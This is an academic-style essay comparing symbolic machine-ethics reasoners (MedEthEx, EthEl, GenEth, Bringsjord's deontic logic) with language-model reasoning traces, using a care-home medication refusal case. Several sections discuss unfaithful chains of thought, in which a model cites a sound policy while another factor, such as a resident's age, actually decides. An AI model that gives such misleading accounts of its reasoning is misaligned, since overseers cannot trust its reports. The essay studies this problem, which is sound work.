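# Whether natural-language reasoning traces give the justifications machine ethics sought

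## What machine ethics wanted a machine to be able to say

Machine ethics is the field that tries to give machines ethical principles, or a procedure for finding them, so that they can settle ethical questions without a person controlling them. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, conceived the programme around the turn of the century. Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Moral Machines*, recall that most people then considered the idea science fiction. The field differs from the ethics of using machines, where the human user is always responsible for avoiding harm. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, compare an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which a person steers, with a Roomba, which moves around the room on its own.

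Many machine ethics researchers wanted a machine that would behave well and could also justify its actions by citing an ethical principle that people accept and that the machine was actually following. Some wanted the justification to be a proof. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, now write out reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can cite written rules. Whether it counts as the kind of justification these researchers sought depends on exactly what they required.

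### Acting from principles

The philosopher James Moor supplied the vocabulary. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with ethical impact agents, machines whose operation helps or harms someone, whether or not anybody intended it. The robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar are an example because they reduce the exploitation of child jockeys. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design. A cash machine checks the balance and pays out the right amount because its engineers made it work that way, but it contains no principle about honesty. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about varied situations, apply general principles to it, and work out a resolution when the principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

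Moor recommended the explicit agent as the field's target because full agents might never exist and he thought implicit ones were too modest a goal. An explicit agent, in his phrase, acts from ethics and not merely according to it, which echoes Kant's contrast between acting from duty and acting merely in line with it.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, acknowledged that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and that an explicit agent might only "act as if it had" general principles. Anderson and Anderson report the view that neural networks, which learn from examples, fall in a grey area between the two. This ambiguity did not trouble Moor much because he proposed to judge robots from the outside. People would treat the robot as if it had beliefs and goals, ask it for justifications, and compare these with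 the justifications that good human decision-makers give. He expected this to be a more credible test than counting matching verdicts, since humans often disagree about the right verdict.

As Moor states it, though, the test measures how persuasive a justification is. A machine could pass with an excellent argument that had nothing to do with how it reached its decision.

### Why the Andersons wanted explicit principles

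Susan Leigh Anderson accepted Moor's distinction but thought he had missed why it matters. If two machines always reach the same, correct verdicts, but one works them out from an ethical principle and the other follows answers its designer built in for each kind of case, only the first can cite a principle to explain why it acted as it did. People who must live with the machine will ask for that explanation, and on her view they will not accept the machine as ethical unless it can give an intuitively acceptable principle "that it has used to calculate its behavior, expressed in understandable language", as Anderson and Anderson put it.

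Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, point out that designers probably cannot list every situation a care robot will meet and mark the better action in each. But which action is better depends on a much smaller set of features, such as harm, benefit and respect for a person's autonomy. A rule stated in terms of those features also applies to situations the designers did not foresee, and an auditor can inspect it. The rule can also serve as the justification. If the program prints the same rule it used to select the action, the printed reason is unlikely to differ from the real one.

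The Andersons separated justifying an act from being morally responsible for it. They were answering the objection that a machine has no consciousness or free will, so it cannot be a moral agent and has no business justifying anything. They agreed that holding a being morally responsible for an act requires supposing that it has intentionality and, in some sense, free will, and that it would be hard to establish that a machine has either. But to do the right thing and justify it, they argued, a machine need only act in a morally correct way and be able to cite an acceptable principle that it is following. Moor argued similarly that nobody denies that a computer plays chess well just because it lacks free will. As for blame, people could hold a robot causally responsible and then repair it.

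The Andersons' reply depends on what "following" a principle means. A program that looks up a rule and computes a verdict from it plausibly needs no mind to follow that rule. An engineer can find where the rule enters the computation, change the rule, and watch the verdict change. For a machine with no such place, we still need an account of what following a principle would be, and the reply doesn't give one.

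Anderson and Anderson name colleagues who were uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions at all, and Susan Leigh Anderson herself saw reasons to start with programs that only advise people.

### The demand for proof

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, set a stricter standard. Their robots would perform only actions that a program could prove permissible in a deontic logic, a formal language with symbols for what an agent ought to do, may do and must not do. Overseers would have access to a proof for every meaningful action. The robots would also have to do whatever their ethical code made obligatory, subject to ties and conflicts between the available actions.

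Bringsjord and colleagues wanted proofs so that people could trust the robot. A robot that has passed every test may still go wrong in the next case, because past success does not entail future success. A proof avoids that gap, but it establishes only that an action conforms to the chosen code, given the facts as someone has entered them. They took no side on which code that should be. Human overseers would choose it and could combine theories, with a utilitarian rule for dosing painkillers and a stricter one for mercy killing. If the automated reasoning could not reach a verdict, the robot would suspend its action and people would decide.

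### Six conditions

Together, these writings imply six conditions that a machine's justification has to meet. The list is a reading of the Andersons and of Bringsjord's group, who emphasize different conditions and do not set them out in this form.

- The principle is explicit. The machine contains a statement of it, in some form that people can inspect. Both groups insist on this, and it is what separates Moor's explicit agents from his implicit ones.
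- People accept the principle. For Anderson and Anderson the people are ethicists in consensus, and a machine should not decide matters on which ethicists have none. Bringsjord and colleagues leave the choice to the overseers. Susan Leigh Anderson later allowed the general public a say about driverless cars, so even within one research programme the answer to "accepted by whom?" moved.
- The principle is operative, meaning that it in fact made a difference to what the machine did. This is the Andersons' emphasis: the machine must cite the principle it used, and a respectable principle that happens to fit the action will not do.
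- The verdict follows from the principle and the facts. Bringsjord's group stressed this most, since a proof is exactly a sequence of steps in which a stated rule licenses each one.
- Like cases get like verdicts. Anderson and Anderson report Susan Leigh Anderson's view that an ethical theory may be incomplete for now but that consistency "is crucial". Two cases are ethically identical, on the pair's later definition, when they share the same relevant features to the same degree. If an action is right in one and the comparable action is wrong in the other, then either somebody has misjudged a case or the description has left out a difference.
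- A person can understand the account. Both groups ask for this. Bringsjord's group wanted proofs explained in ordinary English, and they chose a style of proof close to the way mathematicians argue because the main alternative, which many theorem-proving programs use, is nearly unreadable to humans.

The list requires that the principle be accepted, but not that it be true. Engineers can reasonably settle for this, though a widely accepted principle can be wrong.

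A program that applies a stored rule usually meets several of these conditions at once. The rule is explicit because someone typed it in or had the program learn it in that form, it is operative because the program runs on it, and identical inputs get identical verdicts. Other machines can meet some of these conditions without meeting the rest. For example, a machine may cite an excellent rule in clear English when that rule played no part in its decision.

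### A patient declines medication

Anderson and Anderson's work in machine ethics offers a case for testing the conditions. They imagine a robot that helps look after residents of an assisted living facility. It reminds one resident to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable. He is busy talking and says he will take it later. The robot accepts this because little is at stake yet and the choice is his. By the second reminder, more is at stake, because a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without the dose. He ignores the robot. It explains the problem and, when he still doesn't agree, informs a nurse.

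Respect for the man's autonomy conflicts with the duty to prevent harm, and a system can give too much weight to either. Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video in which a reminder robot asks a woman to show it her empty pillbox and then lectures her on the importance of her medication, while a relative watches over the internet. They thought this was paternalistic towards a competent adult.

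A competent adult declines a prescribed painkiller, and a care system must either accept the refusal or notify an overseer, such as the nurse on duty. Suppose the facility's policy, written in plain English, is to respect a competent resident's refusal but notify a nurse if missing the dose is likely to cause serious harm. Applying this policy requires judging whether a night of bad pain counts as serious harm.

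### What a language model does with the case

Suppose a language model runs the care system. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The computation depends on billions of numbers. Training sets these numbers, first on very large amounts of text and then towards useful behaviour, and no programmer writes them in as rules. To produce a sentence, software repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model on the result.

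Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Given the policy, the doctor's note and the resident's reply, a model might write that the resident is competent, that the policy is to respect such refusals unless serious harm is likely, that the doctor expects severe pain, and that the nurse should therefore know. It would then answer that the nurse should be notified. A trace like this, which names or quotes a written rule and applies it to the case, is a policy-citing trace. "Policy" here means any written rules a developer or deployer wants the model to apply, published or not. Because the model computes each token from the text before it, the trace can shape the answer, but the model might have favoured notifying the nurse whatever the trace contained.

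Chance enters as well. The software usually does not take the most probable token every time but draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The model assigns each candidate token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p​ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all the candidates and *T*, the temperature, sets how much room chance gets. Say the trace has reached the words "a night of pain is", and only two continuations are in play: "serious", with a score of 2, and "tolerable", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the model continues with "serious" in about 73 runs out of 100 and with "tolerable" in 27. At a temperature of 0.5 the split is about 88 to 12, and as the temperature approaches zero the higher score wins every time. The choice matters for what comes after it, because a trace that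 has called the pain tolerable will more naturally go on to accept the refusal. A long trace involves hundreds or thousands of such draws, so two runs on the same facts seldom match word for word. Many of the differences are only wording, but some reach the verdict.

When the field set its terms, machines that could write such things were not expected soon. Bringsjord and colleagues assumed in 2006 that machines could not work directly with natural language and would not "for the foreseeable future". Nobody could give a robot Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in English and tell it to comply, so ethicists and logicians would first have to translate every code into formulas. A care home can now paste its policy into a language model and get back an account in English that cites the policy and applies it to the resident. An intelligible account is therefore easy to get, but it is hard to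 be sure that the cited rule produced the verdict, because a language model holds no typed-in rule for an engineer to point at. A rule-based program provided that assurance with almost no extra work. In the interview that Anderson and colleagues published in 2021, Michael Anderson was already considering this kind of machine. He said that systems produced by deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, arise "in a black-box fashion", and he found it difficult to see how anyone could ever guarantee that they would behave ethically.

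## Explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose the care system has notified the nurse, and the resident asks why. He may want an explanation, which is an account of what led to the decision, or a justification, which is an account of why the decision was right, or at least permissible. "Your doctor expected severe pain" could be either, so people easily mistake one for the other.

### Reasons that favour, guide and explain

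Philosophers of action distinguish more finely between three kinds of reason, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" an action. A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which somebody acts. An explanatory reason helps explain the action, whether or not it favoured the action or guided the person.

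One consideration can play several of these roles. If a finance minister taxes sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, that consideration both motivates the minister and counts in favour of the tax. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which motivates her but does not count in favour of the tax.

Explanatory and motivating reasons can differ, as they do when Othello kills Desdemona. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, but she has been faithful, so the killing is explained by his belief that she hasn't. Most philosophers hold that normative reasons are facts, and on that view a false claim justifies nothing, however sincerely someone relies on it. If the doctor's note predicts mild discomfort and the model misreads it as severe pain, the trace may accurately describe what produced the answer without justifying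 it. An error in the note itself is a harder case, because some philosophers think that what we ought to do depends on what we are in a position to know.

A single normative reason seldom settles a question. The resident's wish counts against calling the nurse and the coming pain counts in favour, so a justification has to cite reasons that outweigh those on the other side.

It is unclear whether a language model has motivating reasons, since these seem to require a point of view from which something looks worth doing. We can set that issue aside and ask only which reasons led to the decision. A trace is faithful if it reports those reasons correctly and leaves out none that mattered. Listing good reasons is not enough, because someone can see a reason for doing something and not act on it. For example, a person might see two reasons for vacuuming early, that there will be no time later and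 that it will annoy a rude neighbour, and act on only one of them.

### Four accounts of one notification

The facts of the care home case and the system's decision to notify the nurse are the same throughout the table. Only the reason stated in the trace and what actually decided the case vary.

| | The trace gives a sound ground | The trace gives a bad ground |
|---|---|---|
| The stated ground decided the case | The trace cites the doctor's warning, and the warning decided it. This explains and justifies. | The trace gives the resident's refusal less weight because he is 91, and his age decided it. This explains but does not justify. |
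| The stated ground played no part | The trace cites the doctor's warning, but his age decided it. This justifies but does not explain. | The trace states that residents who ignore a reminder lose their say, but his age decided it. This does neither. |

The notification is the right outcome under the policy in all four cases. A trace that accurately reports a bad reason is still useful, since an engineer who reads it learns that the system discounts old people's refusals and can try to fix that. But the two traces that cite the doctor's warning can match word for word, so reading them will not show which one is faithful, and researchers have had to design experiments to find out.

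### Does it matter what caused the decision?

Perhaps the difference between those two traces is unimportant. The argument for thinking so runs as follows:

1. To justify a decision is to show that it was right or permissible, and normative reasons are what show this.
2. Whether a consideration favours a decision depends on the facts of the case and the standards that apply to it. It does not depend on what went on inside the decision-maker.
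3. So we can judge a justification on its merits, as mathematicians judge proofs. A valid proof establishes its theorem whoever wrote it, even if the author guessed the theorem first and found the proof afterwards.
4. A reasoning trace can state the relevant facts and standards and connect them to the verdict.
5. Therefore a trace can justify a decision that it did nothing to cause.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that justifications need only normative reasons. Their main comparison is with an American appeals court. The appellate judge typically accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. She doesn't investigate whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is biased toward the police. The real causes of the decision may be hidden even from the trial judge. Babic and colleagues conclude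 that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model that nobody can explain, much as they have trusted paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works.

They do not extend their argument to traces. They doubt that anyone should automate justification, because the facts a machine can learn do not determine which ethical principle to adopt. A trace that cites a policy partly avoids this problem because people at the care home chose the principle, but the policy's words "serious harm" still need interpreting.

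The comparison with proofs is also limited, because new facts can defeat an ethical justification, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever else is true. Suppose the resident told his doctor yesterday that he would rather be in pain than drowsy when his daughter visits. Every sentence in the trace is still true, but the trace may no longer justify calling the nurse. Because the missing fact is about the resident and not the model, we can still judge the justification on its merits, but we have to look beyond the trace to do it.

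#### Pretexts

A respectable justification can conceal that a decision was made on improper grounds. Babic and colleagues grant in a note that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appellate judge, but they treat this as an extreme exception. Their own examples suggest that the exception is broader. They allow that a patient's race should perhaps never enter into decisions about organ transplants, whatever the consequences. Such a rule prohibits deciding on a particular ground, so we need to know something about the actual ground for a decision to tell whether it complies.

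They also imagine a transplant queue in which fifty older white patients in poor health are all ahead of fifty young, healthy Black patients. They find it hard to see how this could be justifiable. If coin flips had set the order, they accept that someone could defend it as procedurally neutral, though they think a lottery is usually the wrong way to allocate organs. The queue is identical in both versions, so the defence depends entirely on a claim about how the order was produced, and it fails if that claim is false. Some justifications therefore contain an explanation. Administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies, is also concerned with pretexts.

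#### The next case

If the doctor's warning decided the case, a 60-year-old resident with the same warning would also get a nurse, and a 91-year-old with only mild discomfort would not. If age decided it, the reverse would be true. The trace is the same in both cases, so a care home reading it cannot tell which to expect.

Babic and colleagues acknowledge that we want to know people's motives so that we can decide whether to trust them in future, but argue that machines have no readily discernible motivations and are "only useful or not useful". They have a point, since the home would learn more from a record of ten thousand decisions than from any one trace. But a record covers only the kinds of cases that have already come up. Testing has the same gap, which led Bringsjord's group to ask for proofs.

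#### The principle the machine follows

A sound argument that played no role in the decision also fails the Andersons' requirement that the machine follow the principle it cites. The philosophy of action has a parallel case, in which someone rescues a child from a burning house for the reward. The child's danger justifies the rescue, but the rescuer deserves little credit because they don't respond to that danger as a moral reason. The Andersons cannot rely on the point about credit, since they set moral responsibility aside. Their requirement is better understood as practical, because people cannot use a defence composed separately for each act to predict how the machine will treat them in future.

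A language model makes this problem worse because it can produce defences so easily. It can write a fluent case for calling the nurse and an equally fluent one for leaving the man alone. Babic and colleagues concede that decision-makers can generate false justifications, but answer that having to state a reason at least exposes it to scrutiny. That is right, but it makes the justification depend on the scrutiny, and a good-looking trace provides very little justification by itself.

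The argument succeeds for individual verdicts. Without knowing anything about the model, the nurse can compare the trace with the policy, the doctor's note and what she knows of the resident, and conclude that the decision was right. The argument fails where the applicable standard forbids deciding on certain grounds. It also gives no assurance about the machine's conduct in general, which was much of what the Andersons wanted.

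### How writers on AI draw the line

Many AI researchers turned to justification because they were dissatisfied with explanations. Babic and colleagues criticize LIME, a widely used method for explaining the output of opaque models. Suppose such a model refuses Steve a loan. LIME fits a simple linear model that reproduces the refusal in his case, and an explainer can use it to tell him that he would have got the loan if his income had been a certain amount higher. Another applicant would get a different linear model, because each one approximates the opaque model only near a particular case. Babic and colleagues object that Steve expects the actual basis for the refusal but receives a rationalization, which doesn't morally defend the refusal either.

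Muralidharan and Savulescu define algorithmic justifiability as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. They argue that this serves fair procedure, trustworthiness, contestability and planning better than openness about the algorithm's inner workings does. On this definition the algorithm supplies the understanding, while Babic and colleagues, including Savulescu, want people to supply it. The claim about planning seems to need the further assumption that the algorithm usually gets such cases right, because otherwise knowing why one decision was correct would not help someone plan for the next.

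Other writers focus on people who want to challenge a decision. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that a person contesting a decision needs the rationale for it as well as transparency about the system. Henin and Le Métayer's *Beyond Explainability* pairs justifiability with contestability in its subtitle, and Alfrink et al. place their work in a small but growing literature on AI systems that stay open to human intervention. For example, an applicant who learns that income decided her case can ask whether the lender measured it correctly, but she needs to know why the lender relied on income to argue that it shouldn't have.

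In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define an explanation as an account of why and how a model produced an output. They want the answer to depend on the stated steps and the account to include every critical cause. They also list soundness, meaning that the reasoning meets standards such as logic or legal constraints, but say that faithfulness does not strictly require it because a model can itself reason badly. An accurate report of bad reasoning therefore explains a decision without justifying it.

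*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tests whether models can defend their arguments on the merits. The researchers gave nine models 200 ambiguous moral dilemmas and separated the reasoning before each verdict from the justification after it. A judge model identified the pattern of each argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, and posed the critical questions that go with that pattern. Two judge models scored the answers for acceptable premises, relevance and sufficient grounds. The models defended their prior reasoning better than their later justifications. In every model whose reasoning the researchers could score, the reasoning and the justification used different patterns of argument on at least 20% of the dilemmas.

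So the public defence is often not the argument the model had just written out. But the researchers compared two texts, and the verdict may not have come from either. For two of the models, they had only a summary of the reasoning. A high score also doesn't show that the verdict was right, because the method deliberately lets both utilitarian and duty-based defences score well.

### Joining machine ethics to explainability

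Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, tried to design a program whose justifications would also be its explanations. Their example is a hospital robot that must either answer a patient's request or recharge its battery, without knowing whether the patient wants a glass of water or needs resuscitation. The program considers each state ω the world might be in. For every principle ψ that applies in that state, it constructs an argument that certain options are permissible. The argument gives each of those options a force:

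force = P(ω) × relevance(ψ)

Here P(ω) is the probability of the state and relevance(ψ) is a number that reflects the principle's rank. The program sums the forces behind each option, adds the option's expected utility (a measure of how well it serves the robot's other goals), and picks the option with the highest total. It stores the arguments so that people can consult them later.

If we invent numbers for the care home's case, severe pain might have a probability of 0.7 and mild discomfort 0.3. The principle of notifying a nurse about serious harm has a relevance of 10, and the principle of respecting refusals in other cases has a relevance of 6. Notifying has a force of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and accepting the refusal has a force of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. Adding expected utilities of 1 for notifying and 2 for accepting gives totals of 8 and 3.8, so the program notifies the nurse. Together, the stored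 arguments and the utilities explain this choice because the program used them to make it.

Baum and colleagues say that such a system may not be verifiably ethical but that its behaviour is always "justifiable". This is a weak guarantee, because the chosen option has to be permissible under only one applicable principle in one possible state, and high utility can then be enough to get it chosen. If the utility of accepting the refusal rises from 2 to 7, perhaps because the home is short of nurses, its total becomes 8.8 and the program leaves the man in pain. Baum and colleagues knew that their method gives up strong guarantees, and they wanted moral constraints to override other goals entirely in dangerous settings.

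They also considered a robot whose decision-making component is a black box produced by machine learning. They suggested that someone might reconstruct its arguments afterwards, but these could be rationalizations that do not reflect the true reasons, and they left that problem to future research. A language model that writes a trace fits neither design. The argument comes before the answer, as in their program, but nothing guarantees that the model uses the argument to reach the answer.

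## What symbolic ethical reasoners offered as justification

Machine ethics researchers had already built programs whose arguments produced their answers. A symbolic ethical reasoner justifies its verdict on an action with a derivation, which starts from facts and principles written in a formal language and reaches the verdict by steps that each follow a stated rule. The Andersons and Bringsjord's group both built such reasoners and tested them on cases involving patients and medicines. The Andersons' program learned its principle from ethicists' judgements, whereas Bringsjord's group wrote out several ethical codes and used automated reasoning to find what followed from each.

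### A medical principle learned from four cases

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, wanted to make ethics computable, partly to prevent harmful behaviour by increasingly autonomous machines. Their prototype, MedEthEx, advised health workers on one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult has rejected a recommended treatment and the worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind.

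The team used three duties from a well-known set of principles in biomedical ethics: nonmaleficence (do not harm the patient), beneficence (promote the patient's welfare) and respect for autonomy. These are prima facie duties, so each one holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Such theories include no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case, and the team wanted a program to find one.

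Each action has a score for each duty, from +2 if it fully satisfies the duty to −2 if it seriously violates it. The program subtracts one action's scores from the other's to find which action does better on each duty and by how much. Described this way, the dilemma has only 18 possible cases. The team gave the program the right answer to four of them and created four wrong answers by swapping the two actions.

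The program learned by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. It started with a rule under which every action was preferable to every other, then narrowed the rule until it covered only the right answers. In English, the resulting principle is that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. The principle also gave the right answer in the other 14 cases. As far as the team knew, nobody had stated it before, although they thought it was implicit in ethicists' judgements.

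The team took its correct answers from a discussion of similar cases by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and assumed that other bioethicists agreed. Getting all 14 right therefore shows that a short rule can reproduce expert opinion, which is useful but doesn't show that the opinion is correct.

### The resident's refusal in numbers

The Andersons then put the principle into EthEl, a system that reminds elderly people to take their medicine, with notifying an overseer in place of trying again. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest possible harm from missing it, the greatest possible benefit from taking it, and how many hours it would take for the harm to develop and the benefit to disappear. As time passes, EthEl raises the scores for notifying and lowers those for not notifying, and it contacts the overseer once the principle favours doing so.

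The same procedure can be applied to the care home's resident. The scores and thresholds are invented, but they follow the English version of the rule. Notifying the nurse is preferable if it scores no more than 2 points lower than accepting the refusal on autonomy, and also scores either at least 1 point higher on nonmaleficence or at least 3 points higher on beneficence. Accepting scores +2 on autonomy if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't, while notifying scores −1. Each bracket lists nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy in that order.

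| Situation | Notify | Accept | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reminder, slight loss of comfort, refusal not fully autonomous | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 2, −2) | Accept |
| Second reminder, severe pain expected, refusal not fully autonomous | (2, 1, −1) | (−2, −1, 1) | (4, 2, −2) | Notify |
| Second reminder, severe pain expected, refusal fully autonomous | (2, 1, −1) | (−2, −1, 2) | (4, 2, −3) | Accept |

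When the system notifies the nurse, its justification is that the man's refusal was not fully autonomous, that accepting it would have violated the duty not to harm him, and that the principle favours notifying in such a case. Anyone who has the scores can check the result by redoing the subtraction.

In the last row, the system leaves a man in severe pain because of a single extra point for autonomy. That may be right, since he is entitled to refuse, but the learned principle conflicts with the care home's own policy of notifying a nurse whenever serious harm is likely. The result depends heavily on whether his refusal counts as "fully autonomous". The Andersons required the decision to be intentional, to rest on enough understanding of the consequences, and to be sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. Before the system can calculate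 anything, someone has to decide whether a man who is chatting and ignores a robot's reminder meets that standard. The doctor's input to EthEl doesn't include a rating of the refusal's autonomy, so the designers seem to have fixed that score in advance.

### From the rule back to its cases

Anderson and Anderson (2014) extended the method to other domains with GenEth, a program that learns a principle in dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist enters cases, identifies the features that matter and marks the better action in each case. When two cases with the same description have opposite verdicts, the program flags them so that the ethicist can add a missing feature or use a finer scale.

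One of their examples is whether a car should take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. The program learned a principle with five clauses from six cases. One clause favours the action that does better at keeping to the speed limit, provided it isn't much worse at preventing imminent harm to people. Under this clause, the car takes over from a driver who is going far too fast for no apparent reason. Another clause favours whichever action better prevents imminent harm, so the car leaves the driver in control when they are speeding to get a passenger to hospital.

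GenEth can trace each clause to the cases behind it. If the car takes control from another driver, the justification can include the clause that decided the action and the earlier case that supports it. This gives a driver who objects more to dispute than the clause alone would. She can argue that the ethicists misjudged the earlier case, or that hers is different because she also had an injured passenger.

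To test the principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 dilemmas from four domains and compared their answers with the program's. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every dilemma. But 60% of the dilemmas came from the training cases, and one ethicist worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or about 85%. The ethicists disagreed most about whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma for which MedEthEx had learned its principle. The test compared only verdicts, so an ethicist could agree with the program while rejecting the clause it relied on.

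### Proving what two hospital robots will do

Bringsjord and colleagues imagined an intensive care unit in 2020 with two robots, R1 and R2, on the night shift. R1 looks after a patient on life support who should gradually recover. R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very expensive painkiller. R1 could switch off the life support without authorization to obtain organs for five other people, an action called *term*. R2 could withhold the painkiller for a while to save the hospital money, an action called *delay*.

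Standard deontic logic can express that something ought to be the case, but not who ought to bring it about. In a hospital, saying that the patient ought to get her painkiller doesn't assign the job to either robot. Bringsjord's group therefore used a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, which has operators for agents. In simplified notation, Ought(R2, not *delay*) means that R2 ought to see to it that the medicine isn't delayed, and Does(R2, not *delay*) means that R2 sees to it. The group then wrote four candidate codes.

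| Code | What the robots ought to do | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ought to switch off the life support | No |
| J* | As in J, and R2 ought to delay the painkiller | No |
| O | R2 ought not to delay the painkiller | No |
| O* | As in O, and R1 ought not to switch off the life support | Yes |

A list of outcomes accompanies the codes. The group marked the outcomes with plus and minus signs, adding exclamation marks for emphasis, to avoid suggesting that people must measure outcomes in units of utility.

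| | R2 gives the painkiller on time | R2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps the life support on | +!! | − |
| R1 switches it off | −! | −!! |

For each code, a human overseer can ask whether the best outcome, +!!, is provable. The proof for O* goes as follows:

1. O* is in force.
2. O* includes O, so Ought(R2, not *delay*).
3. O* also adds Ought(R1, not *term*).
4. The robots carry out their stringent obligations, and these obligations are stringent, so Does(R2, not *delay*) and Does(R1, not *term*).
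5. According to the list of outcomes, these two actions together produce +!!.

The proof fails for O because that code requires nothing of R1, so R1 might switch off the life support. J and J* require R1 to switch it off. To show that an outcome can't be proved, a program can find a counter-model, which is a possible situation where all the premises are true but the outcome doesn't occur.

The proof shows that if the robots follow O* and the premises are true, both patients get the care they need. Step 4 is an assumption about the robots, and engineers would have to build robots that satisfy it. The same reasoning proves that J* leads to −!!, the worst outcome. A robot that killed its patient under J* could present a flawless proof that its code required the killing.

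The signs in the list of outcomes were also chosen by hand, so the four queries show which code leads to the result people had already marked as best. They do not provide independent evidence that O* is morally right. The queries are still useful because someone might easily adopt O, which contains nothing objectionable, without noticing that it leaves the patient on life support unprotected.

Bringsjord's group preferred formal proofs to tests because a system that passes its tests can still fail on the next case. They called formal proofs produced by machines "perhaps the single most effective tool at our disposal for establishing trust". They also thought deduction suited ethics. Ethicists state their theories as sentences and draw conclusions from them, so a defence of what someone ought to do already relies on logic.

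### Verified robots and double effect

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, applied similar ideas to a physical robot, with a second robot playing the human. A separate ethical layer simulates each available plan and compares the results, putting human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. This order comes from Asimov's laws, which the team chose because they are simple and familiar, not as a workable code. The ethical layer also logs its beliefs, the options it compared and the rule it applied, so that people can reconstruct a decision afterwards.

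The team checked the layer with a model checker, a program that explores every possible combination of inputs and tests whether a stated property always holds. Bremner and colleagues say this can show that the robot's "actions are taken for the right reasons", meaning that the robot always chooses in line with its code, given what it believes. They acknowledge that it cannot show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing. People still had to set the thresholds in that code. In the experiments, two plans counted as equally safe for the human if both kept the human at least 1.5 metres from the danger. The model checker also worked on a translation of the robot's program, so its guarantee holds only if the translation is accurate.

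Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, formalized a principle that many people seem to apply to dilemmas. An action with both good and bad effects is acceptable if it isn't otherwise forbidden, the good sufficiently outweighs the bad, the agent intends some of the good and none of the bad, and the bad effects are not a means to the good ones. They tested it on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. Their program permits diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but not pushing a person in front of it.

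To tell a means from a side effect, the program deletes every statement that mentions the things involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still follows. With the third person removed, diverting the trolley still saves the two, so his death is a side effect. If the plan is to push him instead, removing him means the two are no longer saved, so his death is a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this definition far from perfect. They also considered it important that the agent would rather not have faced the choice at all, but they left this condition out because it was too hard to formalize.

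They suggest that their method could also check systems built in other ways, including neural networks, if those systems expose a few parameters. The doctrine depends on what the agent intends, so the checker would need reliable information about the system's intentions. A language model's reasoning trace may fail to provide this kind of information.

### Who supplies the premises?

A derivation is only as good as its facts and principles, and people supplied nearly all of these in symbolic systems. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim object to the Andersons' reliance on ethicists' intuitions, which they consider inconsistent and easily swayed by irrelevant details. The Andersons had defended this reliance in earlier work, arguing that people who have thought long and deeply about ethics are better judges than most. Hooker and Kim cite a survey that found ethicists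 unexceptional, but they concede that it concerned ethicists' behavior, not their judgments about cases.

Hooker and Kim also criticize the scoring of autonomy. Suppose a company sends an innocent manager to prison through false testimony to raise its share price. If ten thousand shareholders each gain 1 point, they argue, the violation of her autonomy must count for −10,001 to outweigh the benefit, whereas −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This objection would be decisive against a program that added up the scores, but the learned principle instead sets minimum differences for particular duties, and a clause can require a minimum for autonomy that no amount of benefit can offset. Anderson and Anderson say they had proved that fixed weights could not capture how the duties interact. The training cases still determine those minimums, so the objection becomes a question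 about who chose the cases.

Their disagreement about the medication case is harder to answer. Following Buchanan and Brock, the Andersons hold that the system should not notify anyone when the patient would lose only a little comfort, because notifying would violate his autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree because, on their theory, an action violates someone's autonomy when it interferes with a coherent plan of action, and a patient who merely prefers that the supervisor not know has no such plan. They also assume that notifying does more good, so their principles favour it. If notifying led the patient to lose privileges he planned to use, the system would need his informed consent.

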